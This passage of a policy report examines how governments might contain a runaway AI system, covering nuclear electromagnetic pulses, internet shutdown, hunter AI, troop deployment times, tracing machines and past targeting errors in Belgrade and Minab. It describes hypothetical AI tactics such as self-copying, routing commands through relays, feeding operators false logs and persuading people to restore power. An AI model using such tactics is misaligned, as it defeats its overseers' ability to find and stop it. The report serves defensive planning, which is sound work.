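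The pulse reaches a huge area, but most of that area gets a weak one. Vermeer estimates that a single detonation would produce more than 75 percent of the peak field strength over roughly 100,000 square kilometers. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take about 50 to 100 detonations. He offers this to illustrate scale and does not propose it. For a tenth of the world's land, the same arithmetic gives about 150:

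10% × 150 million km² ÷ 100,000 km² per detonation = 150 detonations

Each electromagnetic pulse acts almost instantly, but a series would take longer because the atmosphere has to recover between detonations. Vermeer describes the recovery time as unknown.

He considers a pulse viable only if four conditions all hold:

1. The pulse would damage or disrupt enough of the electronics the AI system needs.
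2. The attacker has enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them.
3. The attack would hurt the AI system more than it hurts people's ability to survive and keep fighting it.
4. Other nuclear powers would not respond with a massive attack of their own.

The first condition is doubtful for data centers in particular. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field inside to about a tenth, so a field at 75 percent of peak strength outside falls to 7.5 percent at the servers. Vermeer sees no practical way to determine how much damage would result without setting off a real pulse. The attack might still cut off the machines' power by wrecking the grid, but the third condition would then be harder to meet, because hospitals and water pumps use the same grid.

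Meeting the fourth condition would make the attack much slower. Without communication beforehand, the launches would look exactly like a nuclear first strike, and other governments would have to believe the explanation within a missile's flight time. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four conditions can be met, especially for a worldwide attack.

#### Internet shutdown

A government might shut down the internet to stop an AI system from copying itself and coordinating its existing copies. Vermeer examines three parts of the internet that a government might try to disable.

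Networks route traffic by constantly exchanging information about which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone companies stopped doing so, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. To cause this, the US government would need to control most of these companies at once, and many are based abroad. Monitoring systems would also detect the change and probably reverse or filter it automatically.

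The domain name system turns a website's name into a numerical address. Its top level consists of 13 root servers run by 12 organizations, nine of which have their headquarters in the United States. The other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. This concentration makes the system an easier target than routing, although the root servers have nearly 2,000 copies worldwide.

Even if all of them stopped responding at the same time, lookups would not fail immediately, because many other servers keep their own stored records. More lookups would fail as those records expired, and most would fail after about a day. A capable AI system could still use numerical addresses directly or consult a saved list. The measure might therefore hinder people's use of the internet much more than it hinders the AI system.

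**Physical connections.** Networks meet at exchange points, buildings where companies link their equipment. Vermeer cites one count of more than 1,500 active exchange points and another of more than 1,000 that connect more than one network. In early 2025, more than 600 undersea cables were active or planned. Traffic is concentrated enough that disabling a small share of these sites would seriously disrupt it. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer judges that it could not be done quickly enough to be useful. Satellites and private links would still carry some traffic.

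Partial disruption can still delay copying. If it cuts connection speed to a hundredth of normal, copying the one-terabyte model from the earlier example takes more than nine days instead of 2.2 hours. Slow links would barely affect coordination among existing copies, however, because orders sent as a short text message would still arrive in a tiny fraction of a second.

Vermeer stresses that all three methods contain the system without removing it. People would then have to find and delete its copies without the internet, which they normally use for this kind of work.

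#### AI tools

The third option is to use other software against the AI system. One version, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and take up computing capacity that the hostile system could otherwise use. The other, "hunter/killer AI", would search for the hostile system and delete it.

Both would have to break into many kinds of machines and compete with an opponent that adapts. A hunter would also have to stay under human control, and Vermeer suspects that this may keep it from winning, since a tightly restricted tool might lose to an unrestricted opponent. The hunter's main advantage would be hardware, because governments could give it whole data centers, while the hostile system might have to rely on hijacked machines.

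Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative. The Hugging Face attack has since shown that AI agents can establish themselves in another organization's network. But their owner had not authorized the attack, which shows why controlling such agents is harder than getting them into a network.

The options can interfere with one another. Vermeer suggests sending the AI tools first, then restricting the internet, with a pulse as the last resort. The tools spread over connections that a shutdown would cut, so a government that panicked and shut down the network first could block them.

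### Threats that are not worldwide

Vermeer set aside local measures such as cutting power to a data center. He also left out strikes on power and computing sites, as well as high-powered microwave weapons, because a first look suggested that they would be hard to scale worldwide. That reason is sound for the global case he studied, but he never evaluated strikes, so the paper is not evidence that they don't work against AI systems.

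Scale is not an objection when the AI system is in one known building. Vermeer says that where authorities can identify specific targets, measures that cause less collateral damage than a pulse, such as cutting the power to a group of data centers, would probably be better.

A hundred known data centers in one region would not be too many to strike. US forces hit ten times as many targets on the first day of the 2026 Iran campaign, but only after long preparation. In a sudden crisis, a lack of addresses, consent and aircraft in range would limit strikes.

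The reason can also be strong when the threat is not worldwide. Suppose an AI system runs on 50,000 hijacked office computers in a single city. No air force could sensibly bomb them all. The difficulty of a strike depends on how many separate places the system can run from and how many other people share those places. A system spread across five continents may be easier to strike than the one in the city if it still depends on three large data centers.

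Gruetzemacher proposes three classes of containment, ranging in scale between one building and the whole world. The mildest includes closer monitoring, isolating particular machines and using AI tools against the system. The middle class includes cutting off networks and denying the system computing capacity. The most severe shuts down power and production, and he reserves it for preventing an existential disaster. Most incidents would call for the first two classes, in which a government could disconnect one site or one country's networks without acting globally.

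### Time to start and time until it works

A measure that officials can order in five minutes may take a day to have any effect. In the table, the start time is the time from approval to the first action. The one-day figure for name lookup comes from Vermeer, and most of the other times are rough estimates based on the work each measure involves.

| Measure | Time to start | Time until it works |
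|---|---|---|
| Cyber operation with access already in place | Minutes | Minutes to hours |
| Cyber operation without access | Days to months | Minutes to hours after entry |
| Cutting grid power to one data center | Minutes to hours, if the utility cooperates | At once, or when backup generators run out of fuel |
| Stopping name lookup | Unknown; needs control of 12 organizations | About a day for most lookups, and possibly never against a capable AI system |
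| Stopping routing | Unknown; needs control of most backbone companies | Probably minutes, unless networks reverse it |
| Disconnecting exchange points and cables | Hours for a few sites, far longer for hundreds | Gradually, and never completely |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Hours to days without a prepared plan, plus about half an hour of flight | At once where electronics fail; unknown for a series |
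| AI tools | Unknown; no government has announced one | Unknown |

Stopping name lookup would take effect about two hours after the 22-hour limit of the earlier fast attack, even if all 12 organizations complied immediately. A power cut could also take too long to work if the data center had a day's worth of fuel, unless someone also shut off the generators, as fire crews did at Amazon's sites in the Gulf. Cyber operators who already had access could finish with most of the 22 hours left, provided that the system was still running on the machines they had entered.

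## Ground troops and mobilization: days to months

Cutting the power to a data center works only until someone restores it. Soldiers guarding the switch can keep the power off for weeks without damaging the building. Getting them there takes hours if they live in the same city, and months if a government has to assemble an army and ship it overseas.

### What fills the time before arrival

The delay between an order and a working force on site has five stages, and a high-readiness unit has done much of the first two in advance.

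| Stage | What happens | Common causes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Soldiers receive the order and travel to their base | Leave, distance, outdated phone numbers |
| Equipment | Units issue weapons, repair vehicles and pack ammunition | Missing parts, or equipment on loan to another unit |
| Transport | Aircraft, trains or ships carry people and vehicles | Too few aircraft, or weeks at sea |
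| Reception | The unit unloads and matches crews with their vehicles | Crowded ports, weak bridges, border paperwork |
| Supply | Fuel, food and spare parts begin to arrive | Trucks and depots that are not yet in place |

Much of this work is clerical. The U.S. Army's *Sustainment Throughout COVID* describes how one brigade began preparing in January 2020 for a planned deployment to the Middle East. The brigade processed its soldiers, issued new equipment, listed its cargo and confirmed what had to move.

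Transport limits how quickly even light troops can deploy. Hooker (2024) calculates in *Why NATO's reaction force needs to be rapid to be relevant* that one battalion with its supporting units fills 18 flights by the C-17, a large transport aircraft, and that each aircraft can make about one flight a day, so six aircraft would need three days to move it. Tanks are so heavy that armies send most of them by rail or sea.

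### The American brigade on 18 hours' notice

The US Army's 82nd Airborne Division, at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, always keeps one of its three brigades, with more than 3,000 soldiers, ready to leave at short notice. But the division is required to be able to deploy only a minimum of one company, about 200 soldiers, within 18 hours, according to Task & Purpose's *‘We’re always ready’*.

The division met this standard in its best-known recent test. On December 31, 2019, supporters of Iran-backed militias attacked the US embassy in Baghdad, and the Pentagon announced that it was sending paratroopers. *Emergency Paratrooper Deployment Is First for New Army Response Force* (2020) describes them loading aircraft early the next morning and shows them landing in Kuwait on January 2.

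Accounts differ on how many soldiers left within the 18 hours. *Nearly 800 Soldiers return home after Middle East deployment* (U.S. Army, 2020) reports only that the brigade's "first elements" were in the air by then. *82nd Airborne soldiers who rapidly deployed to Middle East in January return* (Dickstein, 2020) cites Pentagon officials as saying that the first battalion deployed in that time. The Army's wording is safer to use in an estimate, and the deployment still meets the standard if those first elements included a company.

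The Army sent most of the rest of the brigade after an American airstrike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani on January 3. Dickstein puts the total at about 3,000 soldiers in the first week of January, while a division spokesman said 3,500 in AP's *On short notice, US fast-response force departs for Mideast*. A reasonable estimate is therefore 18 hours for the first company to leave, two days for it to reach the Middle East and about a week for the brigade.

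About 100 Marines who were already in Kuwait reached the embassy first. They flew to Baghdad on December 31, while the paratroopers were still packing in North Carolina.

Deployment times vary considerably with distance and equipment. In June 2020, one of the division's companies left for Washington within eight hours of the order, which Task & Purpose attributes partly to the short journey. A no-notice exercise in 2016 also stayed inside the United States, but the U.S. Army's *82nd Airborne Division leads Emergency Deployment Readiness Exercise* gives 96 hours from the alert to a parachute landing in Louisiana, with 14 vehicles and two howitzers also dropped.

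The division can also move more slowly when it isn't needed the next day. *More than 1,000 US soldiers preparing to deploy to the Middle East* (Britzky and Cohen, 2026) reports that officials approved written orders on March 24, during the war with Iran, and that the first soldiers expected to leave within a week. *Thousands of US Army paratroopers arrive in Middle East as buildup intensifies* (Reuters, 2026) reports that paratroopers had begun arriving by March 30. The government had been considering the deployment since at least March 18. Six days from order to arrival is a reasonable figure for a crisis deployment with some time to prepare.

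Once the alert brigade deploys, it is unavailable for the next emergency. Another brigade takes over the alert, but the division has only three. Sampson (2026), in *82nd Airborne soldiers have Middle East deployment extended out to a year*, reports that parts of the division will stay in the region for a year. Whether the 18-hour figure holds in late 2026 depends on which brigade is on alert and how much of it is at home.

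### NATO's forces at 10, 30 and 180 days

The core of NATO's former spearhead force was a brigade of about 5,000 troops. According to NATO (2025), the force's leading elements could be ready to move in two to three days. But Hooker judged that the British mechanized brigade that had this role in 2024 would have to travel by sea and would take at least four weeks to arrive.

NATO replaced this force in July 2024 with the Allied Reaction Force. The new force has 40,000 personnel and must be ready for its mission within ten days of an alert, according to *NATO's Allied Reaction Force* by the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. It is part of the NATO Force Model, in which member states promise troops at three levels of readiness. The time limits in the table come from NATO (2025) and the troop numbers from the Bundeswehr.

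| Tier | Days until ready | Troops | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–10 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 10–30 | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| 3 | 30–180 | 500,000 | 800,000 |

It is unclear whether these totals include the 40,000. NATO describes the reaction force as part of the model, while the Bundeswehr counts the 800,000 in addition to that force. Counting the 40,000 in the first tier is the cautious choice. They also include sailors, pilots and cyber specialists, so the number of soldiers available to guard buildings is smaller.

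#### Whether the troops would be ready

Hooker calls the timelines "extremely ambitious" and sees no clear reason why the new model would avoid the old one's failings. He advocates a different force of paratroopers who can travel by air, so he has a reason to stress how slow the present one is. His point about sea travel still holds for any unit with heavy vehicles.

*The new NATO Force Model* (Deni, 2024) recommends surprise exercises and inspections to check that the promised units have their people, training and equipment. NATO says it verifies the forces members offer, but it doesn't publish the results by unit. The exercises outsiders can see are much smaller than the promised force. In early 2025, about 10,000 personnel from nine countries, equal to a tenth of the first tier, practiced deploying to southeastern Europe, and they knew the date beforehand.

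The United States then reduced its share. American officials told allies on May 22, 2026, and US European Command announced the change on June 3, according to Mediafax's *SUA notifică NATO că își schimbă contribuția în Alianța Nord Atlantică*. The cuts affect mainly aircraft and ships. Rasquinho and Pala (2026), in *NATO says reduced US military role in Europe will strengthen alliance*, cite a New York Times report with these numbers:

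- F-16 and F-15E fighters fall from about 150 to 100.
- Maritime surveillance aircraft fall from 26 to 15.
- All eight refueling aircraft go.
- An aircraft carrier and a submarine armed with missiles go elsewhere.

Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, said the cuts changed planning assumptions but did not withdraw troops from Europe, according to the Polish broadcaster TVP World. He also expected the United States to send the most it could if someone attacked a member. By July, NATO's top commander, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, told AP (2026) that European allies had filled most of the gaps. He had also been preparing alternative plans.

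The June cuts may not change the troop numbers in the tiers, but they affect how soon troops could safely arrive, since transport aircraft and ships need protection on the way. Two separate American decisions affect ground forces more directly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Reduces Forces Committed to NATO, Tells Allies to Step Up* reports that the Pentagon canceled an armored brigade's deployment to Poland in May 2026, having decided the year before to remove a brigade from Romania. An armored brigade already in Poland can reach a Polish site in about a day, while one in Texas needs weeks.

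### Three large call-ups

To use more than the forces on alert, governments have to call up reservists and assemble whole armies. The intervals below run from the order to the first large use of the troops. Most of the numbers come from the governments themselves.

| Call-up | Order | Size | First large use | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Gulf War | August 7, 1990 | More than 500,000 troops in the region | Ground offensive, February 24, 1991 | 201 |
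| Russia, war in Ukraine | September 21, 2022 | 300,000 reservists | 82,000 in the war zone by October 28 | 37 |
| Israel, war in Gaza | October 7, 2023 | About 300,000 reservists in two days, later 360,000 | Ground offensive, October 27 | 20 |

The American figure of seven months overstates how long the movement itself had to take, because it includes diplomacy and a change of plan. Paratroopers were in Saudi Arabia within about two days of the order, and the first heavy division had its tanks there by late September, after about seven weeks. In November, President George H. W. Bush decided to roughly double the force, and the United Nations gave Iraq until January 15 to leave Kuwait. The heavy division's seven weeks are a better guide for a smaller operation overseas.

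Russia's figure, by contrast, makes its army look ready sooner than it was. Defense Minister Sergei Shoigu reported on October 28 that the call-up was complete, but 218,000 of the 300,000 men were still in training. Some of those at the front had arrived with a few weeks of preparation or less. Recruitment offices had relied heavily on paper records and had summoned men too old or too ill to serve.

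#### Why Israel was fast

Israel took about two days to call up about as many reservists as Russia did. It could move this fast because most of them had served in the army as conscripts, belonged to a fixed unit and had trained with it since. Many reserve units also have their own depots stocked with vehicles and weapons, so soldiers collect equipment they already know. Israel is small enough that a reservist can drive from home to a depot and on to the front in a few hours.

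However, some of the units called up lacked helmets and body armor, so families and donors bought them. The offensive began almost three weeks after the attack, partly because soldiers needed refresher training and partly because the government was weighing its plans and the fate of the hostages.

Nearby troops also did not always arrive in time. On October 7, the first soldiers reached Nir Oz, a village near the Gaza border, about six hours after the attackers did, by which time the attackers had left. The army had units within driving distance, but the attack had overwhelmed its local headquarters, and commanders did not know where help was needed most.

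American reservists in air units can also move quickly when the country is preparing for war. The National Guard is a reserve force that serves both the states and the federal government. DVIDS's *Nordhaus, Raines Praise Enlisted Force for Delivering 'Always Ready, Always There'* (2026) reports that its air branch activated more than 6,500 members in 15 days for the Iran campaign and delivered forces from 40 wings to the Middle East in eight days. The Guard's leaders gave these figures in a speech praising their own members and called the eight days a record, so the figures are closer to the best case than to the usual one.

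### What troops can do at a data center

Soldiers who control a data center can let the staff switch off one row of servers and leave other customers' machines running, which a bomb can't do. They can also keep the servers off afterwards, which may matter more. An AI system might persuade, pay or threaten someone to restore the power, and a guard at the door makes that much harder.

The engineers who cut the power need to know the building. A large data center usually has more than one connection to the grid, batteries that take over at once and generators that start within seconds, so a soldier who opens the wrong breaker may only start the generators. The troops would mainly protect the engineers, escort them past anyone who objects and control fuel deliveries. They could also hold the substations that feed the site so that nobody reconnects it from outside.

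Guarding a hundred buildings for a month would take a large force, even though bombers might hit all of them in a day. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a data center and its substation need 40 guards at any moment. Three eight-hour shifts take 120 people, and a fourth group for rest and emergencies brings the total to 160, about one company. A hundred such sites would take 16,000 guards, plus drivers, cooks and medics.

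All of this assumes that troops can reach the data center. At home, or in a country that has asked for help, they can drive there. In a country that refuses them entry, seizing a data center means an invasion, and troops would have to suppress air defenses and secure a way out. Special forces might raid one building abroad, as US forces did in Caracas, but raiders leave within hours, so they can't keep the power off.

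If a government cut off networks for weeks, it would need people far from any data center to deliver water, direct traffic and carry messages between hospitals. Troops have done comparable work for a long time. *New York Guardsmen worked almost a million hours as prison guards* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that New York sent more than 8,000 Guard members into its prisons after staff went on strike in 2025. Nearly 2,600 were still there in August 2026. The prisons stayed open, but the state had thousands fewer soldiers for anything else. In a long shutdown, slow forces could be useful even if they arrived three weeks after the attack.

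### The police officer down the road

Police would almost certainly be the first to arrive at a domestic data center. A patrol car can reach most urban sites within minutes, and a few officers are enough to accompany an engineer to a switch if the owner cooperates. They could not hold a site for a month or defend it against an armed group.

The National Guard comes next in the United States, with a reaction force in each state. According to a fact sheet reported by the Colorado television station KRDO, a quarter of the force's members should be available within 8 hours, half within 12 and all within 24. Hawaii's force has 500 members, so about 125 should be available after 8 hours, nearly enough for the invented site above. The training also suits the task, since DVIDS lists area security and the protection of critical infrastructure among the force's duties.

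The table compares these forces' arrival times with the 22 hours left in the fast attack described earlier. The times start when the order is given, so they exclude identification and approval, which also use up part of the 22 hours. The arrival times are rough estimates based on the cases above.

| Force | Likely arrival after the order | Within 22 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Local police | Minutes to an hour | Yes |
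| State National Guard reaction force | 8 to 24 hours, plus the drive | Part of it |
| Airborne company, inside the United States | 10 to 24 hours | Possibly |
| Airborne company, sent to the Middle East | About 2 days | No |
| NATO reaction force | Up to 10 days, plus travel | Only units that happen to be close |
| Mechanized brigade by sea | 4 weeks or more | No |
| Army built from reservists | 3 weeks to 7 months | No |

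US law limits what federal troops may do at home, so the choice between police, Guard and army depends on more than speed. Availability is also a problem, since about 42,000 Guard members were already on duty at home and abroad in April 2026, according to the Department of War's *Nordhaus Underscores National Guard's Indispensable Role* (2026). *'Addicted to the Guard'* (Seck, 2026) reports that one Guard leader wants a "traffic cop" to sort the competing demands of governors and the federal government. An AI incident that affected every state would produce 50 such demands at once. KRDO reports that the Pentagon planned for about 23,500 troops nationally in these quick reaction forces, which would cover the hypothetical hundred sites with little left over.

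A government could borrow part of Israel's method by assigning a nearby Guard unit to each large data center in advance, storing the equipment close by, and having the unit walk through the building with the engineers once a year. Recall and travel would then take hours, and the soldiers would know which doors to guard.

### An attacker inside the mobilization system

Every stage between the deployment order and the troops' arrival relies on software. Units recall troops by phone and use databases to track who belongs to which unit, what cargo weighs and which ships have space. Civilian companies provide much of the transport, using networks that the armed forces do not control.

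Damage to one such company can hold up cargo around the world. In 2017 the NotPetya worm crippled the computers of the shipping company Maersk, which was not its intended target. Trucks lined up outside port terminals whose gates would not open. According to Greenberg's account in Wired, the company needed ten days to rebuild a network of 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. An army waiting for its tanks at such a port would have lost most of those ten days.

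The armed forces may not know that an intruder is already in their contractors' networks. In 2014 a Senate Armed Services Committee inquiry counted at least 20 successful intrusions in a single year into the networks of companies that move American troops and supplies. It linked the intrusions to China and found that the military's transport command had known of two. Security has presumably improved since then, but the Hugging Face break-in showed that attackers' tools have too.

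An AI system could cause delays without destroying anything. It could change the weights on a cargo list, so that loaders have to check every pallet, or send reservists a false message with the wrong assembly point. After a few such errors, commanders would have to confirm orders by hand.

Older ways of calling up troops offer some protection against hacking. Israel has used code words on the radio to call up reservists, and a unit can keep a printed list of names and a fixed meeting place. Russia's paper summonses in 2022 produced many mistakes, but a hacker could not have deleted them all in one night. These methods work well for a company of 200 people who live near their base, but they would be far slower for a division with thousands of vehicles, which needs ships, trains and fuel from dozens of suppliers in the right order.

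## Finding the machines and confirming that the system has stopped

Every force described so far has to locate the machines running an AI system before it can send a missile or a patrol car. Finding them can take far longer than reaching them. Afterwards, someone has to establish whether the system has stopped, which is harder than checking whether a building is still standing.

### Why a strike needs both a culprit and an address

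A government that knows only who is responsible for the system, or only where its machines are, can easily attack the wrong thing or have nothing to attack.

Suppose investigators trace an attack to a hospital's server room, and planners order a strike without asking who controls the servers. The hospital may be another victim, because attackers often send commands through machines they have broken into. If the hospital is abroad, its government may treat the strike as an act of war. In another case, officials may know which company's model is responsible but have no target to strike, because the model has copied itself to machines nobody can find.

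Investigators may also learn which model carried out an attack before they learn who was running it, and they may learn both without knowing whether anyone intended the attack. Intent matters a great deal in deciding what force, if any, to use. A government that sent the agents on purpose will not switch off its machines, but a company that lost control of its agents by accident probably will once it knows, so bombing the machines would be unnecessary.

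### What the RAND players were missing

Smith and colleagues ran their exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each run lasted about two hours. The 50 players included 17 current or former government officials, and the rest were mostly analysts from RAND and other research organizations.

The players wanted to confront China if it was responsible, but to cooperate with it rapidly if the culprit was a rogue AI agent. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that would ideally include China. A government that had wrongly guessed that China was responsible and started moving forces toward the Taiwan Strait would have had trouble asking for China's help a week later.

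In the second half, the players learned who the culprit was, but the problem of location got worse, because the agents had spread through systems all over the world. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. They discussed options ranging from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, and were unsure how best to carry any of them out. They said they lacked:

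- a way to analyze an unfamiliar AI agent quickly and trace its origin or owner, since most of the people who could do this work for private companies;
- information about activity on private networks, which the government would have to get from the owners;
- a list of the infrastructure to disconnect first (they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which covers whole industries);
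- a plan for finding compromised machines, tracking them and shutting them down;
- communications that the agents had not compromised, a gap that players raised in one run;
- an existing channel to China for this kind of emergency.

Some players also wanted to capture a copy of the AI model and study it. Bombing a server would destroy the copy on its disks, which may also hold the addresses of the system's other machines. Police or soldiers could instead seize the server and give it to investigators, which is a reason to prefer them for the first site when time allows.

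Much of what these officials and analysts asked for was information.

### From a network address to a building

An investigation would normally start with the victims' records and go through five steps.

1. **Address.** The victim's logs show which internet address the commands came from, and when.
2. **Provider.** Public registries show which company holds that address. The street address in the registry is often a head office, with no servers in it.
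3. **Customer.** The provider looks up who was using the address at that moment. Cloud companies keep reassigning addresses, so a clock that is wrong by an hour can point to an innocent customer.
4. **Building.** The provider matches the customer's rented machine to a physical server. The rented machine is often virtual, meaning a program that behaves like a separate computer, and the provider's software can move it to other hardware.
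5. **Check.** A technician disconnects the server for a few minutes while the victims watch whether the commands stop.

The last step gives the most convincing evidence, but it can also warn the system that someone has found it.

With good records and a cooperative provider, the third and fourth steps might take an hour. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists the questions officials must answer before they order a shutdown, including where the incident originates, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, and how they will verify the result. Officials must also know who controls that measure and how to contact them, which is easy to overlook. If nobody has a telephone number for the night shift at the right data center, a government may end up planning an air strike on machines that a technician could have shut down.

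### Where the trail breaks

Relays are the most familiar obstacle. An attacker who controls machines in several countries can pass each command through all of them, so the victim sees only the last machine. Suppose there are three relays and each provider takes six hours to answer. Investigators tracing the commands back get the first relay's records after 18 hours, and the provider that hosts the attacking machine answers after 24. In the fast attack described earlier, officials had only 22 hours left, so they would run out of time before anyone approved a strike.

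The parts of an AI agent may also be in different places. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains that an agent consists of a model and a "harness", the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. A harness on a rented computer in one country can send requests to a model in another. Investigators tracing an attack back from the victim would reach the harness first. If a strike destroys only that computer, the model can direct a new harness as soon as one is running elsewhere.

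When an AI system runs on rented machines, the knowledge needed to find them and confirm that it has stopped is split among several companies. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical medium-sized firm that licenses a powerful model, adapts it for hacking work and runs it on leased capacity in a shared data center. Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities. It feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The table adds what each party would probably know.

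| Party | What it knows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the original model | Which firm licensed the model | Control over the agent and its hardware |
| Firm running the agent | Where it leases capacity | Accurate logs |
| Data center operator | Which racks and power feeds the firm uses | Knowledge of the software on them |
| Hacked organizations | The addresses used against them | The machines behind those addresses |

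Someone would have to combine the records of all four parties, and the firm running the agent has no reason to think anything is wrong. Colgan and colleagues chose this case because the hardware can be identified, and many real cases would be harder.

Each additional copy makes it less likely that investigators will find them all. Suppose ten copies are running and investigators have a 90 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. Their chance of finding all ten is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. In roughly two cases out of three, at least one copy would still be running even if strikes destroyed every known site.

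Investigators have fewer places to search for a large model because it needs specialized chips, which far fewer companies rent out than rent out ordinary servers. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) propose tracking these chips, since authorities must know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. They identify no technological obstacle to following shipments from manufacturers to data centers, but they give chips that securely report their own location their lowest grade for readiness. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to advanced AI development, but a chip register would be just as useful to someone who only wanted to find one runaway system. It would work less well for systems small enough to run on home computers.

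### Known buildings, unknown contents

The largest AI data centers are hard to hide. The research group Epoch AI maps many of them from satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and estimates their power use partly from the cooling equipment visible outside. A planner could get coordinates for these sites in minutes.

These lists are weighted toward the wrong kind of site for this purpose. Developers need the biggest sites to train new models, but a finished model can run on much less hardware. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites able to run a system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. An escaped system might never return to the site where engineers trained it.

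A satellite image also shows a data center's size but not its tenants. The roof and cooling units look the same whether the servers are running a hostile agent, a weather forecast or a bank's payments. Investigators still need the provider's records to tell which hall is running a particular program, so a public list saves them time only at the fourth of the five steps.

### Belgrade, 1999

In two cases that investigators later examined closely, planners chose the wrong building and the weapons hit it accurately. On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about 20 people.

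George Tenet, the director of the CIA, explained the mistake to the House intelligence committee in July 1999. His agency had proposed the target, which was supposed to be the headquarters of a Yugoslav directorate that bought and sold arms. Officers had the street address of the headquarters but no map showing it. They estimated its position from the numbering of buildings on parallel streets and chose a building a few hundred meters from the right one.

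Three safeguards then failed. The databases of protected buildings did not have the embassy's correct location, although the embassy had moved there in 1996. Satellite images showed no flag or other marking to identify the building as an embassy. Later reviewers checked the coordinates against records that already contained the first error, so they found no discrepancy. An intelligence officer who doubted the location made telephone calls about it in the days before the strike, but the mission went ahead. China's government rejected the American explanation that the bombing was an accident.

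### Minab, 2026

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that Iranian state media counted at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, while Amnesty International counted 156 deaths, including 120 children.

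The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that an unfinished military investigation had found the United States responsible. According to CNN's account, in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, Central Command had worked out the coordinates from old information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been part of it. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarizes a later investigation by Bloomberg, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials. Together with the images that Straight Arrow News describes, it gives this history:

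| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the school building and the base in one compound |
| 2016–2017 | Images show a fence or wall between them and a separate school entrance |
| 2018 | Images show bright paint, a football field and areas for assemblies |
| 2019 | An analyst records changes at the site in a system separate from the main targeting database |
| 2026 | The main database still lists the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the missiles hit it |

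The warnings were also in the targeting software. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarizes a CNN report based on three people familiar with the decisions. They said that alerts had marked some records as needing a new check, and that senior commanders had approved strikes anyway. Two of them gave "expediency" as the reason, according to Straight Arrow News. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, which made fixed sites such as this one a low priority for updates.

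Automation and staff cuts probably made the mistake harder to catch. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, drawing partly on Bloomberg, reports that Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff expected the software to notice outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. No one on the teams that work to prevent civilian harm had reviewed the site. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, though it later refilled some posts.

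Accounts differ somewhat on how old the evidence was. CNN's sources said much of the intelligence for the opening targets was more than ten years old. An earlier New York Times report, cited by Bloomberg, described satellite images about seven years old in which the school did not appear. But images from around 2019 should have shown the fence and the football field. Either the planners used older images than the Times report suggests, or someone had a usable image and missed these details. Newer images would fix the first problem, but the second would require more people with time to examine them.

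By July the Pentagon had not published its findings, so most of these details come from officials who spoke anonymously. But separate reports by several news organizations agree that the main cause was an outdated record that nobody corrected.

### What hasty target lists get wrong

In Belgrade, planners had the wrong building for the organization they meant to target. In Minab, they identified the building they meant to hit, but their description of it was years out of date. A hurried search for an AI system could produce either error. Someone might mistake a provider's head office, listed in a public registry, for its data center, or find the right data center after the system had moved elsewhere.

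The second error would be easier to make than it was in Minab. Satellite images can show a school's fence, playground and children, but a data center looks the same from the outside when one customer replaces another. The analysts' rule in Iran of checking mobile targets first and fixed ones later would also work poorly here, because the software inside a fixed building can move faster than a missile launcher.

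The Minab record had been wrong for about a decade of peacetime, when there was plenty of time to correct it, so haste does not fully explain the error. Preparing a list of data centers years in advance would save hours in a crisis, but the entries could go out of date in the meantime. Planners can record the coordinates, construction and power connections early, since these seldom change, but they need to check the tenants and the suspected system on the day of the strike.

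Such a check need not delay the strike much, because staff can call the provider while crews arm the aircraft and fly toward the target. The crews can still turn back.

Even a small error rate produces many mistakes on a long list. If each entry has a 99 percent chance of being right, a list of 1,000 targets, about as many as US forces struck on the first day in Iran, would contain about ten mistakes. A list of 100 data centers at 95 percent would contain about five. Checking targets against lists of protected buildings would not catch every mistake, because those lists identify embassies and hospitals by address, and a hospital's patient records may be stored on a rack in a data center that no map identifies as holding them.

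In both cases, someone inside the system had noticed a problem but could not put a hold on the target. The officer in the Belgrade case telephoned, and the analyst in the Minab case wrote a note. Software can help if people use it to look for reasons for doubt as well as targets. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag contradictions. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that these had already found some anomalies. That is encouraging, but outsiders cannot check it.

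### A building without grid power

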